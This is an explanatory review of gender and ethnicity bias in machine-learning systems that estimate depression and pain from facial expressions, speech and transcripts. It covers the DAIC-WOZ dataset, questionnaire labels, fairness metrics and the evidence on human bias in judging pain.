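# Gender and ethnicity bias in automated detection of depression and pain from faces, voices and words

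## How depression and pain are estimated from behaviour, and how a gap between groups is measured

Automated detection systems use a person's facial movements, voice or choice of words to estimate whether they are depressed or in pain. They are part of affective computing, the branch of computer science that deals with emotion and bodily feeling. Developers hope to reach people who never see a clinician, follow patients between appointments and, in the case of pain, help people who cannot describe what they feel. In *A systematic review on automated clinical depression diagnosis*, Mao, Wu and Chen (2023) counted 264 studies of depression from about a decade.

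At first, few researchers asked whether the models work equally well for women and men or across ethnic groups. Cameron, Cheong and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction*, found only a handful of studies on bias in predicting mental wellbeing. For pain, Green, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection*, found no such studies. Bias is also hard to measure. Depression is more common in women than in men in surveys, and that difference alone can make a model look biased on one measure and fair on another. The answers that researchers treat as correct when they check a model also contain errors.

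### From a recording to a prediction

Researchers record people, and software turns each recording into a set of numbers called features. Each person or video frame also gets a label, such as "depressed" or "in pain", which is the answer the model should reproduce. A learning algorithm then searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the features. Finally, the researchers apply the rule to recordings that weren't used in training and count the mistakes.

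Much of the depression research relies on one set of recordings, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus - Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ). In it, 189 people in the United States talk to Ellie, an animated on-screen interviewer controlled by a researcher in another room. The interviews last between 7 and 35 minutes (Bailey and Plumbley, 2020, *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*). Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues (2016, *AVEC 2016*) used the corpus for a public competition. For ethical reasons, they released the sound, the transcripts and software measurements of the faces, but not the raw video. Researchers who study faces in DAIC-WOZ therefore rely on these measurements and can't check them for errors against the video. An extended version, E-DAIC, has 275 people. Mao and colleagues found that 39% of the studies they reviewed used DAIC-WOZ or other data from the same series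 of competitions, so a pattern peculiar to a few hundred people can appear as a finding in dozens of papers.

The usual features from video are action units. The Facial Action Coding System gives each visible muscle movement a number. AU4 is a lowered brow, and AU12 is the raised lip corners of a smile. Trained coders can score these frame by frame, and programs such as OpenFace estimate them automatically, along with head position and gaze direction. The 2016 competition package included 20 action units, the coordinates of 68 points on the face, and ready-made scores for emotions such as joy and contempt. Some researchers skip this step and train models directly on images of faces, as Green and colleagues did for two of their four pain models. Training then determines which visual features the models use.

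To analyse voices, many studies use eGeMAPS (the extended Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set), a list of 88 features that speech researchers chose by hand. *Disentangling Depression from Cognitive Decline in Elderly Speech Using Concurrent Clinical Assessments* (2026) sorts them into seven groups: pitch (10 features), loudness (12), spectral balance, or how the voice's energy divides between low and high frequencies (17), cepstral coefficients, which compactly describe the spectrum's shape (16), formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth (18), voice quality, such as roughness (10), and timing (5). The software measures most of these in short slices and then calculates their average and variation across the slices, which reduces a long stretch of speech to 88 numbers.

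Depression can have only a small effect on such measurements. In *Using voice analysis as an early indicator of risk for depression* (2024), young adults who scored in the depressed range spoke about 1.5 semitones lower than the others after adjustment for gender and other factors, but the difference explained only about 2% of the variation in pitch. Men speak on average most of an octave lower than women, and an octave is twelve semitones, so raw pitch indicates a speaker's gender far better than their mood. If one gender is depressed more often in the training data, gender alone improves the model's predictions, and pitch can serve as a proxy, a feature from which the model can infer a speaker's group without being given it. Bailey and Plumbley suspected that the mel-spectrogram, a chart of the energy in each frequency band over time, acts as such a proxy.

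Newer systems replace the hand-made list with features that a neural network has learned from large amounts of unlabelled speech. *Speech-based Clinical Depression Screening* (2024) compared the two kinds and found that the hand-made features were competitive on detection rate but did worse on other measures. No one can tell what a learned feature represents just by looking at it, so a proxy for gender is harder to spot.

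Work on text began with word counts. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) summarises earlier research which found that depressed people tend to use more first-person pronouns, more words for negative emotion and more absolutes. An embedding replaces the counts with a long list of numbers, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. Cameron and colleagues used the language model BERT to produce 768 numbers for each English-speaking participant. With a large language model, researchers can skip the separate features and most of the training. Junias and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a transcript and between one and five labelled examples, and asked for a 0 or a 1.

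Words offer fewer cues to gender than a voice or a face does. *Bias and Fairness on Multimodal Emotion Detection Algorithms* (2022) suggests this is why text was the least biased kind of signal in its tests, which concerned emotion, not depression. Words still offer some cues, such as mentions of a husband or wife.

Each kind of signal (face, voice, words) is a modality, and a study can merge modalities early or late. Early merging trains one model on all the features together, while late merging trains one model per modality and combines their predictions. The baseline system of the 2016 competition used a crude form of late merging. One model classified the audio a hundred times a second and another classified the video thirty times a second. A majority vote over the whole interview gave each model's final prediction, and the system flagged a person only when both predictions were positive.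 The audio model had flagged everyone whom the video model flagged, so the combined predictions were identical to the video model's. *U-Fair* (Cheong, Bangar and colleagues, 2025) merges at a point in between, where a joint layer of the network weights the features that separate layers have extracted from face, voice and words. Cameron and colleagues trained their models on all seven possible combinations of modalities, so readers can see what each modality adds to a gender gap as well as to accuracy.

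### What counts as the right answer

The label for depression usually comes from the PHQ-8, a questionnaire with eight items on loss of interest, low mood, sleep, tiredness, appetite, feelings of failure, concentration, and slowed movement or speech. Respondents rate each item from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 24, and researchers normally treat 10 or more as "depressed". The PHQ-9 adds a question about suicidal thoughts. The cutoff is blunt, since people who score 9 and 10 differ by only one point but are put in opposite classes.

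A questionnaire score is a screening result, not a diagnosis. Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, cite a meta-analysis that compared the PHQ-9, with a cutoff of 10, against semi-structured diagnostic interviews. The questionnaire correctly identified 85% of people with major depression and 85% of people without it. If 100 of 1,000 people in an ordinary population were depressed, it would correctly flag 85 of them but also wrongly flag 135 of the other 900, so most positive results would be false. Köse and colleagues warn that counting high scorers can overstate the prevalence of depression by a factor of two to three.

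A questionnaire and a diagnostic interview can find similar rates of depression but identify different people. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* compared the two in a German survey of 4,483 adults. The questionnaire, scored by a symptom rule rather than the cut-off of 10, found current depression in 2.7% of them, and the interview found it in 3.9%. Only 54.5% of the people the questionnaire classed as depressed were also classed as depressed by the interview, and only 37.9% of those the interview classed as depressed were also classed that way by the questionnaire. A model that predicted one of these labels perfectly would therefore look mediocre when tested against the other. Clinicians' diagnoses are rarely used as labels in language studies. Of the 99 that Mao and colleagues reviewed, 77 used self-report scales and two used a clinician's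 judgement. Clinicians' judgements are more common in studies of faces, where 13 of 18 used them.

Label errors do the most harm to a comparison of groups when they differ between the groups. If men admit less readily to feeling hopeless, some depressed men will score 8 or 9 and the dataset will count them as healthy. A model that reproduces those labels will miss these men but still pass any fairness test that treats the labels as correct. Psychologists look for this problem with tests of measurement invariance, which check whether people with the same overall level of depression answer individual items alike, regardless of group.

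The results mostly support comparing PHQ-9 scores between groups. *Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)*, a study from Peru, supports comparison between the sexes and cites similar results from American students and Spanish patients. *Measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire-9 depression scale* reports one small difference between the sexes, on the sleep item. Shaff, Kahn and Wilcox (2024), in *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)*, found no difference between subgroups in a sample of 1,012 multiracial Americans.

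The exceptions come from Dutch patients at high risk of depression. Among them, sleep trouble counted for more in women's scores and loss of interest for more in men's. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* found that scores from Surinamese and Dutch patients were fully comparable for women but only partly for men. All these tests compare the items with one another, so they would miss a reticence that lowered all nine answers by the same amount.

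Pain has no standard questionnaire with an agreed cutoff. The most direct label is the patient's own rating, given as a number from 0 to 10 or a mark on a line. This rating can depend on how much pain people feel they ought to admit, and Green and colleagues point to the stereotype that links masculinity with tolerance of pain. For patients who cannot report their pain, staff use observation scales such as the Behavioural Pain Scale. Video researchers use the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity (PSPI) score, which adds up action units around the brow, eyes, nose and upper lip to give a score from 0 to 16.

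PSPI measures grimacing. A stoical patient in severe pain can score 0, and a broad smile, which lifts the cheeks, can score above 0. Green and colleagues counted every frame that scored above 0 as pain. A model trained on such labels can at best match the coders' scoring of expressions. If women show pain more openly than men at the same intensity, that difference is already in the labels before training.

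### Rates, gaps and ratios

A yes-or-no prediction has four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a depressed person the model flags, and a false negative (FN) is a depressed person it misses. A false positive (FP) is a healthy person it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a healthy person it clears. All the measures in this literature are calculated from the counts of these four outcomes.

In an invented example, 40 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men are depressed. In each group, a model detects 80% of the depressed people and falsely flags 10% of the healthy people.

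| Measure | Formula | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 32/40 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 6/60 = 10% | 8/80 = 10% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 86% | 88% |
| Balanced accuracy | (detection rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2 | 85% | 85% |
| Precision (how often a flag is right) | TP / (TP + FP) | 32/38 = 84% | 16/24 = 67% |
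| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 38% | 24% |

Accuracy alone can mislead. A model that never flagged anyone would be 80% accurate for these men, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, no better than chance. Detection rate alone misleads in the other direction, by favouring models that flag too many people. In the 2016 competition, the audio baseline detected 89% of the depressed people in the test set and the video baseline detected 78%, but audio correctly cleared only 42% of the healthy people, compared with 79% for video. Balanced accuracy was 66% for audio and 78% for video.

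F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, depends on the base rate, the share of a group that carries the positive label. It can therefore differ between women and men even when a model's error rates are the same for both, as with the invented model, which has a lower F1 for men. Bailey and Plumbley report F1 by gender, as do Junias and colleagues, and a gap as large as the invented model's would not necessarily mean that their models have higher error rates for men.

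To compare groups, researchers turn the same quantities into conditions of fairness:

| Measure | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | detection rate (women) = detection rate (men) | 80% and 80%: holds |
| Equalised odds | equal detection rates and equal false alarm rates | holds |
| Equal accuracy | accuracy (women) = accuracy (men) | 86% and 88%: a gap of 2 points |
| Disparate impact | share flagged (women) / share flagged (men) = 1 | 38/24 = 1.58: fails |
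| Predictive parity | precision (women) = precision (men) | 84% and 67%: fails |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They had loans and college places in mind, where people want a positive answer. A flag for depression is more ambiguous, since it can bring treatment or stigma.

Disparate impact began as a legal concept. US hiring regulators generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) turned that rule into a test for algorithms. The regulation is more cautious than the test, because it treats a low rate only as evidence and allows for numbers too small to be reliable, as the text reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) shows.

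A more basic objection to equal shares as a standard for diagnosis is that a perfect detector would fail it. Such a detector would flag all 40 depressed women and all 20 depressed men, so its disparate impact would be 2, further from the ideal than the flawed model's 1.58. To flag men as often as women, the flawed model would have to flag 38 men, at least 18 of them healthy. Hardt and colleagues made the same objection to equal shares in general, arguing that a perfectly accurate predictor cannot meet the standard when the true outcome differs between groups.

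Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. Cameron and colleagues calculate disparate impact by dividing the women's share by the men's, and Green and colleagues do the reverse. One of Green's pain models has a disparate impact of 0.465, which would be 2.15 by Cameron's definition. Much of this gap between women and men reflects the test images, which showed women in pain about twice as often as men. Cheong and colleagues call Cameron's ratio "statistical parity" and accept values from 0.80 to 1.20. These bounds are asymmetric, since a ratio of 1.23 falls outside them but the same result with the groups swapped, 0.81, falls inside.

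Definitions of "equalised odds" vary even more. Junias and colleagues define it as 1 minus the gap in detection rates, so their value of 0.93 means a gap of 7 percentage points in detection and doesn't reflect false alarms. In Green's results, it appears from the published counts to be the average of the detection gap and the false alarm gap, with 0 as the ideal. Cheong and colleagues again use ratios. Green measures equal accuracy as a difference, Cheong as a ratio, and Cameron as a difference in mean absolute error, which for yes-or-no predictions amounts to the gap in accuracy.

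### Why the measures cannot all agree

In the example a flag is right 84% of the time for women and 67% for men, although the model makes its mistakes at the same rates. The men's group simply has fewer depressed people to find and more healthy people to flag by accident. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, who was studying tools that predict reoffending, put the relation into one line. With p for the base rate,

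false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate.

This follows from the definitions. Precision determines how many false positives there are for each true positive, the detection rate and p determine the number of true positives, and 1 − p determines the number of healthy people, by which the false positives are divided. The false alarm rate is 0.4/0.6 × 6/32 × 0.8 = 0.10 for the women and 0.2/0.8 × 8/16 × 0.8 = 0.10 for the men. If p differs between two groups but precision is the same, their detection rates or false alarm rates must differ, unless the model is perfect.

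Suppose the developers want a flag to be equally likely to be correct for everyone, and raise the men's precision to 84% while keeping detection at 80%. The men's false alarm rate must then fall to 3.75%, or three healthy men instead of eight, and healthy women are almost three times as likely as healthy men to get a false alarm. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) shows that when base rates differ, detection and precision can both be equal only if false alarm rates are unequal. In a worked case in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), with base rates of 50% and 30% and one threshold for all, precision was close to equal, at 73% and 69%, while the false alarm rates were 27% and 9%.

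A study that computes half a dozen fairness measures on data with unequal base rates will find "bias" on some of them, whatever the model. Which measures matter depends on how the model is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equality in missed cases may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, which is a reason to measure the gap in detection rates. A clinician who acts on the flag has more reason to care about precision. The base rates also depend on the labels, so if a questionnaire overcounts depression in one group, it creates part of the conflict between the measures.

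None of these measures can show where a gap comes from. Hardt and colleagues proved that different causal processes can produce identical statistics of group, prediction and outcome, so a gap in detection rates looks the same whether it came from the sampling, the labels or the features.

### Small groups

Researchers have to estimate the rates in these formulas, often from very few people. The validation set of DAIC-WOZ contains seven depressed women and five depressed men. If a model detects four of the seven women, its detection rate for women is 57%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25% to 84% (by Wilson's method; a more conservative method gives 18% to 90%). One more detection would raise the rate by 14 points. If the same model detects two of the five men, the equal opportunity gap is 17 points in the women's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56 points in the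 women's favour to about 32 points in the men's.

Ethnic groups are often smaller still. The study by Junias and colleagues had three depressed Hispanic participants. A model that missed all three could still detect more than half of depressed Hispanic people in the wider population.

When a study includes few depressed participants, its estimate of the best cut-off score on a depression questionnaire can be far off. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* pooled 100 studies with a median of 28 depressed participants. The cut-off that looked best in the individual studies ranged from 3 to 18, although the pooled evidence supports a value near 10.

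A study would need about 290 depressed people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of finding a true difference between detection rates of 80% and 70%. DAIC-WOZ has fewer participants than that in total.

More data from the same people does not solve this. Green's 48,398 pain images show only 25 patients, and neighbouring frames of the same face are nearly identical. Repeated runs have the same weakness. Junias and colleagues ran each version of their language model test 20 times with different examples in the prompt, and tested whether the gender gap was statistically significant across the runs. Every run used the same participants, so a significant result means that the gap persists when the examples change. More runs on these participants cannot show whether it would persist with different people.

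## Prejudice in human judgement of pain and depression, and the routes by which it could enter a model

If observers see less pain in one group's faces, or doctors overlook depression in one group of patients, a model trained on their judgements can repeat the error. Prejudice here means judging the same evidence differently because of a person's group. It doesn't require hostility, and in several experiments Black observers made the same errors as White ones.

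Unequal treatment is easier to document than unequal judgement. Researchers who examined more than 200,000 visits to US emergency departments from 1999 to 2020 report in the Mississippi Free Press that Black patients were 25% more likely than White patients to get only non-opioid painkillers. The records showed no significant racial difference in the type or severity of pain. But a doctor can recognise someone's pain and still withhold opioids, perhaps because they doubt the patient will take them as directed.

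*Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites a more direct comparison, in which doctors underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients, relative to the patients' own ratings. Even this difference doesn't prove prejudice, because the groups may rate their pain differently. *Racial and ethnic differences in experimental pain sensitivity*, a meta-analysis of laboratory tests, found that African Americans tolerated less pain than non-Hispanic White Americans and rated it about half a standard deviation higher. If Black patients also give higher ratings in clinics, a doctor who guessed 5 out of 10 for everyone would underestimate the pain of a larger share of Black patients than of others. To isolate prejudice, researchers have to hold the patient constant and change only the apparent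 group.

### Beliefs about Black patients' bodies

Hoffman and colleagues gave 222 White medical students and residents two short invented cases, a broken ankle and a kidney stone. One patient was identified as Black and the other as White, both by a stereotypical name and in the case notes. Participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a drug. They then judged whether 15 statements about biological differences between Black and White people were true. Eleven were false, such as the claim that Black people have thicker skin. About half of the participants called at least one of the false statements possibly, probably or definitely true.

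The trainees as a whole did not rate the Black patient's pain lower. Those with more false beliefs (one standard deviation above the average) rated it about half a point below the White patient's, while those with fewer (one standard deviation below) rated it about half a point above. Participants with more false beliefs were also 15 percentage points less likely to recommend an opioid for the Black patient. Most of the ten experienced physicians the researchers consulted had chosen an opioid for these cases. The opioid result is weaker than the pain-rating result because it fell just short of statistical significance in models designed for yes-or-no outcomes. The researchers measured beliefs without trying to change them, so the study can't show that the beliefs caused the ratings.

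A companion study asked 92 White Americans online to imagine 18 painful events, such as slamming a hand in a car door, happening to themselves and then to a Black or a White person. Again, the gap appeared among participants with more false beliefs. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, retested one result from this study with 503 people. FORRT's *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed. By the standard that Holzmeister and colleagues used, this means they found no statistically significant effect in the original direction, although they chose sample sizes that gave them a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds as large as the original. They did not repeat the study of medical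 trainees.

The evidence that people assume Black people feel less pain is broader than the evidence linking that assumption to false beliefs about biology. Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain*, found the assumption among White and Black Americans, including nurses and nursing students. In later experiments, they traced it to perceived social status and hardship rather than race itself.

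### Seeing pain in a face

A video model learns from faces, so experiments on faces are closer to its task than written cases are. In *Seeing No Pain* (2021), Mende-Siedlecki, Lin and colleagues ran four experiments with 635 people. Participants watched computer-generated male faces change from neutral to pained over 11 images and stopped at the first image in which they saw pain. The same expressions appeared on Black and White faces, so a difference in the stopping point could not be due to one group grimacing less.

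Participants needed a slightly stronger expression on Black faces than on White faces before they saw pain. In the first experiment, which had 140 participants, the average stopping point on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.345 for Black faces and 0.312 for White faces, a difference of about a third of one image. Participants then prescribed 9.8 grams of pain-relieving cream for Black faces and 10.6 grams for White faces. Race did not affect how readily they saw anger, happiness or fear, but it affected sadness even more than pain, which matters for anyone who asks observers to label faces for depression.

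Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues report that neither stereotypes nor the false beliefs from Hoffman's list were reliably related to the bias in perception. *Assessing the speed and spontaneity of racial bias in pain perception* (Mende-Siedlecki, Goharzad and colleagues, 2022) later found the bias even when a face appeared for only 33 milliseconds. Doing a second mental task at the same time did not change the bias, and Black participants showed it too. It was clearest for ambiguous expressions, so labels for mild pain are the most likely to be affected.

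*What factors fuel racial bias in pain perception and treatment?* combined 40 studies from the same laboratory, with 6,252 participants, and again found that people saw pain less readily on Black faces. This is strong evidence that the result can be repeated with this laboratory's methods. A separate experiment, *Racial biases, facial trustworthiness, and resting heart rate variability*, found that medical students recognised pain later in Black faces and rated it as less intense.

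Other laboratories have reached different results. In *Racial disparities in observers' attention to and estimations of others' pain* (2021), observers gave Black faces higher pain ratings than White faces when the expression showed strong pain, and lower ratings when it showed none. *Racialized bias in pediatric pain* (2025) asked 80 White adults, most of them in the United Kingdom, to rate computer-generated children's faces. The average rating was 4.50 out of 10 for Black faces and 4.57 for White faces, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The adults directed their attention faster to Black faces in pain, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Differences in method may explain some of the conflict, since the point at which an observer first sees pain is a different measure from a rating of its intensity. The children's faces also showed only one pain expression, at two strengths.

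Observers can judge one group's pain less accurately without rating it lower. The psychologist Paige Lloyd and her team filmed Black and White volunteers while a device pressed painfully on a bone in the hand, and again while they pretended to be in pain. *Medical Providers Less Able to Detect Authentic Pain Among Black People*, a news release from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, summarises the team's six studies (2021), which had 904 participants. Observers told real pain from faked pain better in White faces than in Black ones, but the differences were small. In the first study, 111 White observers did slightly better than chance on White faces and no better than chance on Black ones. In another, observers judged whether footballers in photographs were injured or faking, and were right 63% of the time for White players and 59% for Black players.

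Lloyd explains in an article for SPSP that clinicians who prescribe pain treatment also had difficulty telling real from faked pain on Black faces. College students recommended more treatment for White people in real pain than for those faking it, but made no such distinction for Black people. In the first study, observers did not call Black people's pain fake more often overall. Judgements like these would make a model's training labels for Black faces noisier rather than consistently too low.

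Observers may also mistake pain for something else. Plouffe-Demers, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Ethnicity and Pain Recognition*, found that White participants confused pain with disgust more consistently on Black faces than on White ones, but these were preliminary results from 22 people.

### Gender and pain

The best-known experiment on gender used a single video of a five-year-old having blood taken. *Medical Student Assessment of Pediatric Patient Pain* (Reardon, Earp and colleagues, 2021) describes two studies in which people rated the child's pain as more severe when the researchers called the child a boy. Everyone watched the same video, so the difference must have come from the observers.

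*Medical student perceptions of gender and pain* reviewed nine studies, and eight concluded that a patient's gender influenced how students perceived pain. In two, students gave women lower ratings than men although the cases were otherwise identical. The one study that did not reach this conclusion used a video of a gender-neutral child having blood taken and gave the child a boy's or a girl's name.

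Judgements of real children showed a pattern more like Lloyd's. In *Adult judgments of children's pain and fear during venipuncture*, 160 adults' ratings matched boys' own pain ratings 35% of the time and girls' 26% of the time. The adults both underestimated and overestimated girls' pain more often than boys'. But the boys and girls were different children, so the girls' faces may have been harder to read.

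Doctors don't always rate women's pain lower than men's. *How Pain-Related Facial Expressions Are Evaluated* (Dildine, Amir and colleagues, 2023) states that medical providers in the United States underassess women's pain. But in *The relationship between different facets of empathy, pain perception and compassion fatigue*, about 1,200 physicians rated women's pain slightly higher than men's, and the difference came mainly from female physicians. Researchers who find a gender gap in a pain model therefore can't assume that the labels were biased against women without testing the people who made them.

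### Depression: the wrong diagnosis, or none

Clinicians can mistake depression for another illness as well as miss it. *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis* (Olbert, Nagendra and Buck, 2018) found that the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis in the United States were about 2.4 times as high for Black people as for White people. Structured interviews did not remove the gap. Some of these patients may have a mood disorder that clinicians overlooked. *A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses at an Outpatient Behavioral Health Clinic* (Gara and colleagues, 2019) examined the records of 1,657 people at a clinic that routinely screened for depression. Among patients diagnosed with schizophrenia, African Americans were more likely than White patients to screen positive for major depression. Schizophrenia and depression can occur together, so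 a positive screen doesn't prove that the diagnosis was wrong, but it does suggest that a model trained on clinic diagnoses would learn to leave some depressed Black patients out of the "depressed" class.

*Who Is at Risk of Nondetection of Mental Health Problems in Primary Care?* (Borowsky et al., 2000) compared the judgements of family doctors and internists with standard assessments of their patients. The odds that a doctor noticed a mental health problem were about a third lower for men than for women, and about a third lower for African American patients than for White patients. The study covered mental health problems in general, not just depression, and its data are decades old.

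Questionnaires remove the clinician's judgement but depend on what people will admit. *Gender Differences in Self-Reports of Depression* (Sigmon and colleagues, 2005) found that men reported fewer symptoms when the consent form led them to expect a more involved follow-up. A questionnaire also reflects a decision about which symptoms count. *The Experience of Symptoms of Depression in Men vs Women* (Martin, Neighbors and Griffith, 2013) analysed a US survey of 5,692 adults with a scale that added anger, substance abuse and risk-taking to the traditional symptoms. On this scale, 30.6% of men and 33.3% of women counted as depressed, and the difference was not statistically significant. Whether anger and drinking are symptoms of depression or separate problems is open to dispute, and the answer changes how many men a model should identify as depressed.

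Reluctance to report symptoms, or a list of symptoms that suits one group better, can bias labels that come from a questionnaire such as the PHQ-8, but a clinician's prejudice can't directly affect those labels.

### Biased labels

Human prejudice does not always reach a model, but its most direct route is through the labels. Suppose observers need to see a stronger expression before they mark pain on a Black face, so they label some Black patients with mild pain in the training videos as pain-free. If the features reveal which patients are Black, as raw images often do, the learning algorithm can reduce its errors against these labels by setting a higher cutoff for Black patients. If the features contain only action units, the model may be unable to tell the groups apart, and it will then settle on one cutoff between the observers' two standards. Biased labels therefore lead the model to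 treat identical expressions differently only if the features contain a proxy for race.

A test against the same labels would not reveal the problem. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White patients are in pain, and observers recognise pain in 75 of the Black patients and 90 of the White ones. A model that copies the observers perfectly will miss 25 Black patients and 10 White ones, but its detection rate will be 100% for both groups when measured against the observers' labels.

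The risk of prejudice entering a model through its labels depends on who made them and how. PSPI coders score facial muscle movements rather than estimating pain, so their beliefs about who feels pain have less influence, though they can still miss a slight movement. The coders' background may also matter. *Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs* cites evidence that Chinese observers expect a more intense expression than Westerners do when they judge pain from a face.

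To confirm this route, researchers would need recordings with a reference that doesn't depend on observers, such as the measured strength of a painful stimulus. They would train the same model twice on these recordings, once with observers' labels and once with the reference, and test both versions against the reference on new people. The gap between groups would have to be larger in the version trained on observers' labels. They would also have to show the same observers identical expressions on faces of different groups, as Mende-Siedlecki's team did, to establish that the observers judge the groups by different standards. Deliberately corrupting the labels is easier, but it shows only that a model can learn a bias, not that it learned one from real data.

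### Unrepresentative samples

A learning algorithm normally minimises the total number of errors, so a small group has little influence on the rule it learns. Suppose a training set has 900 White and 100 Black participants, and the best rule differs slightly between the two groups. Changing the rule to suit the Black participants would prevent 10 errors among them, but it would add 2 errors per hundred White participants, or 18 in all. The algorithm therefore keeps the rule that suits the White participants. With 500 people in each group, the same change would prevent 50 errors and add 10, so the algorithm would adopt it.

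A group's small share of the sample does little harm if one rule works equally well for both groups and there are enough data to find it, so counting the participants in each group isn't enough to show that the sample caused a performance gap. Recruitment can also distort a sample even when the groups are equal in size. If the depressed women come from a clinic and the depressed men from a university, the women may be more severely ill and their depression easier to detect.

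To confirm that under-representation causes the gap, researchers vary one group's share of the training data while keeping the total number of people, the recording conditions and the label quality the same. They test every version of the model on the same new people and repeat the procedure with different random selections of participants. If under-representation is the cause, the gap should shrink steadily as the smaller group's share rises.

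### One rule for groups that express themselves differently

A model can be biased even with accurate labels and a balanced sample, because equally ill people may look or sound different. Suppose a model flags everyone whose facial score reaches 4, and at the same level of pain one group's scores average 6 and another's average 4. The model would flag most of the first group but only about half of the second. This gap arises because the developers assumed that pain looks the same on everyone, even though no one judged anybody unfairly.

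The size of such differences is uncertain. *Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs* describes a tendency among East Asians to show pain openly only when it becomes unbearable. If some depressed men show more anger than sadness, as the survey by Martin and colleagues suggests, a model that relies on signs of sadness would miss them. Software that measured facial movements in Lloyd's videos found no significant difference between Black and White Americans. This is some evidence against a difference, but the videos showed only 32 people, so a modest one could have been missed.

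To show that the gap between groups comes from differences in expression, researchers would first have to match the groups on pain or depression, using a reference that doesn't depend on expression, and show that the features still differ. Then they would fit a separate cutoff or rule for each group and show that the gap closes on new people. The matching step is essential because separate cutoffs can also close a gap caused by biased labels or a poor microphone.

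### Pretrained components

Many systems contain components, such as a face-recognition network or a language model, that other developers trained for other purposes. These components learn associations from enormous collections of images, speech or text. If women's names often appear alongside words for distress in the text, the language model's embeddings may place them close together. A researcher adds a small classifier and trains it on a few hundred interviews, which are too few to correct every such association. The resulting model could rate a woman as more depressed than a man who gives an identical account, even if every interview has an accurate label.

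A large language model that receives only instructions or a few examples gets even less correction. *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) tested such models for both.

Researchers can change a single cue to a person's group, such as a name or the skin colour in an image, and see whether the prediction changes. This shows whether the finished system responds to the cue, but not where it learned to do so. To test whether the response comes from the pretrained component, they would also have to replace that component while keeping the interviews, labels and classifier the same. The effect of the cue should then change, but this may be because the old component measured some people's faces or voices badly. The best test would compare two versions of one component, trained alike except that the developers removed the suspect association from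 one version's training data. If the gap is smaller with that version, this route is confirmed.

### Prevalence and recording conditions

A model's error rates can also differ between groups because it has learned a true difference in how common depression is. Suppose 40% of women and 20% of men are depressed, and a woman and a man both speak in a way that is twice as common among depressed people as among healthy people of the same gender. The woman's odds of depression rise from 40:60 to 80:60, a probability of 57%. The man's rise from 20:80 to 40:80, or 33%. A model that flags everyone above 50% flags only the woman. Both probabilities are correct, but this threshold will falsely flag healthy women more often than healthy men and miss depressed men more often than depressed women.

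To test this explanation, researchers can select training data in which the same share of women and men are depressed, retrain the model and compare the gaps on the same test set. If equal base rates remove most of the gap, the difference in prevalence is the likely cause. This doesn't settle whether the original difference in depression rates was real, since Martin's results show how much base rates can depend on the choice of symptoms.

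Recording conditions can produce a gap between groups even when the labels and base rates are sound. Lighting that suits pale skin may leave a dark face underexposed, so that the software loses track of the brow. A microphone that cuts off high frequencies may remove different information from women's and men's voices. If a hospital records its depressed patients, who are mostly women, in one room and its healthy volunteers, who are mostly men, in another, a model can learn to recognise the room. Recording the same people in both rooms or with both devices can test for this. If the predictions change with the room or device while the person's condition stays the same, the recording is the cause, and new labels will not fix it.

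## Gender gaps in detecting depression from the voice

The DAIC-WOZ interviews are the most widely used recordings of depressed speech, and the women in them are depressed more often than the men. A model can therefore improve its predictions by detecting whether the speaker is a woman. The interviews are divided into a training set from which models learn, a validation set for comparing versions of a model, and a test set for the final score. Bailey and Plumbley counted the women and men in the first two sets while the competition organisers were still keeping the test answers secret. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) later published the counts for the test set in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*.

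| Part of DAIC-WOZ | Depressed women | Depressed men |
|---|---|---|
| Training set (107 people) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 14 of 63 (22%) |
| Validation set (35 people) | 7 of 19 (37%) | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| Test set (47 people) | 7 of 24 (29%) | 7 of 23 (30%) |
| All (189 people) | 31 of 87 (36%) | 26 of 102 (25%) |

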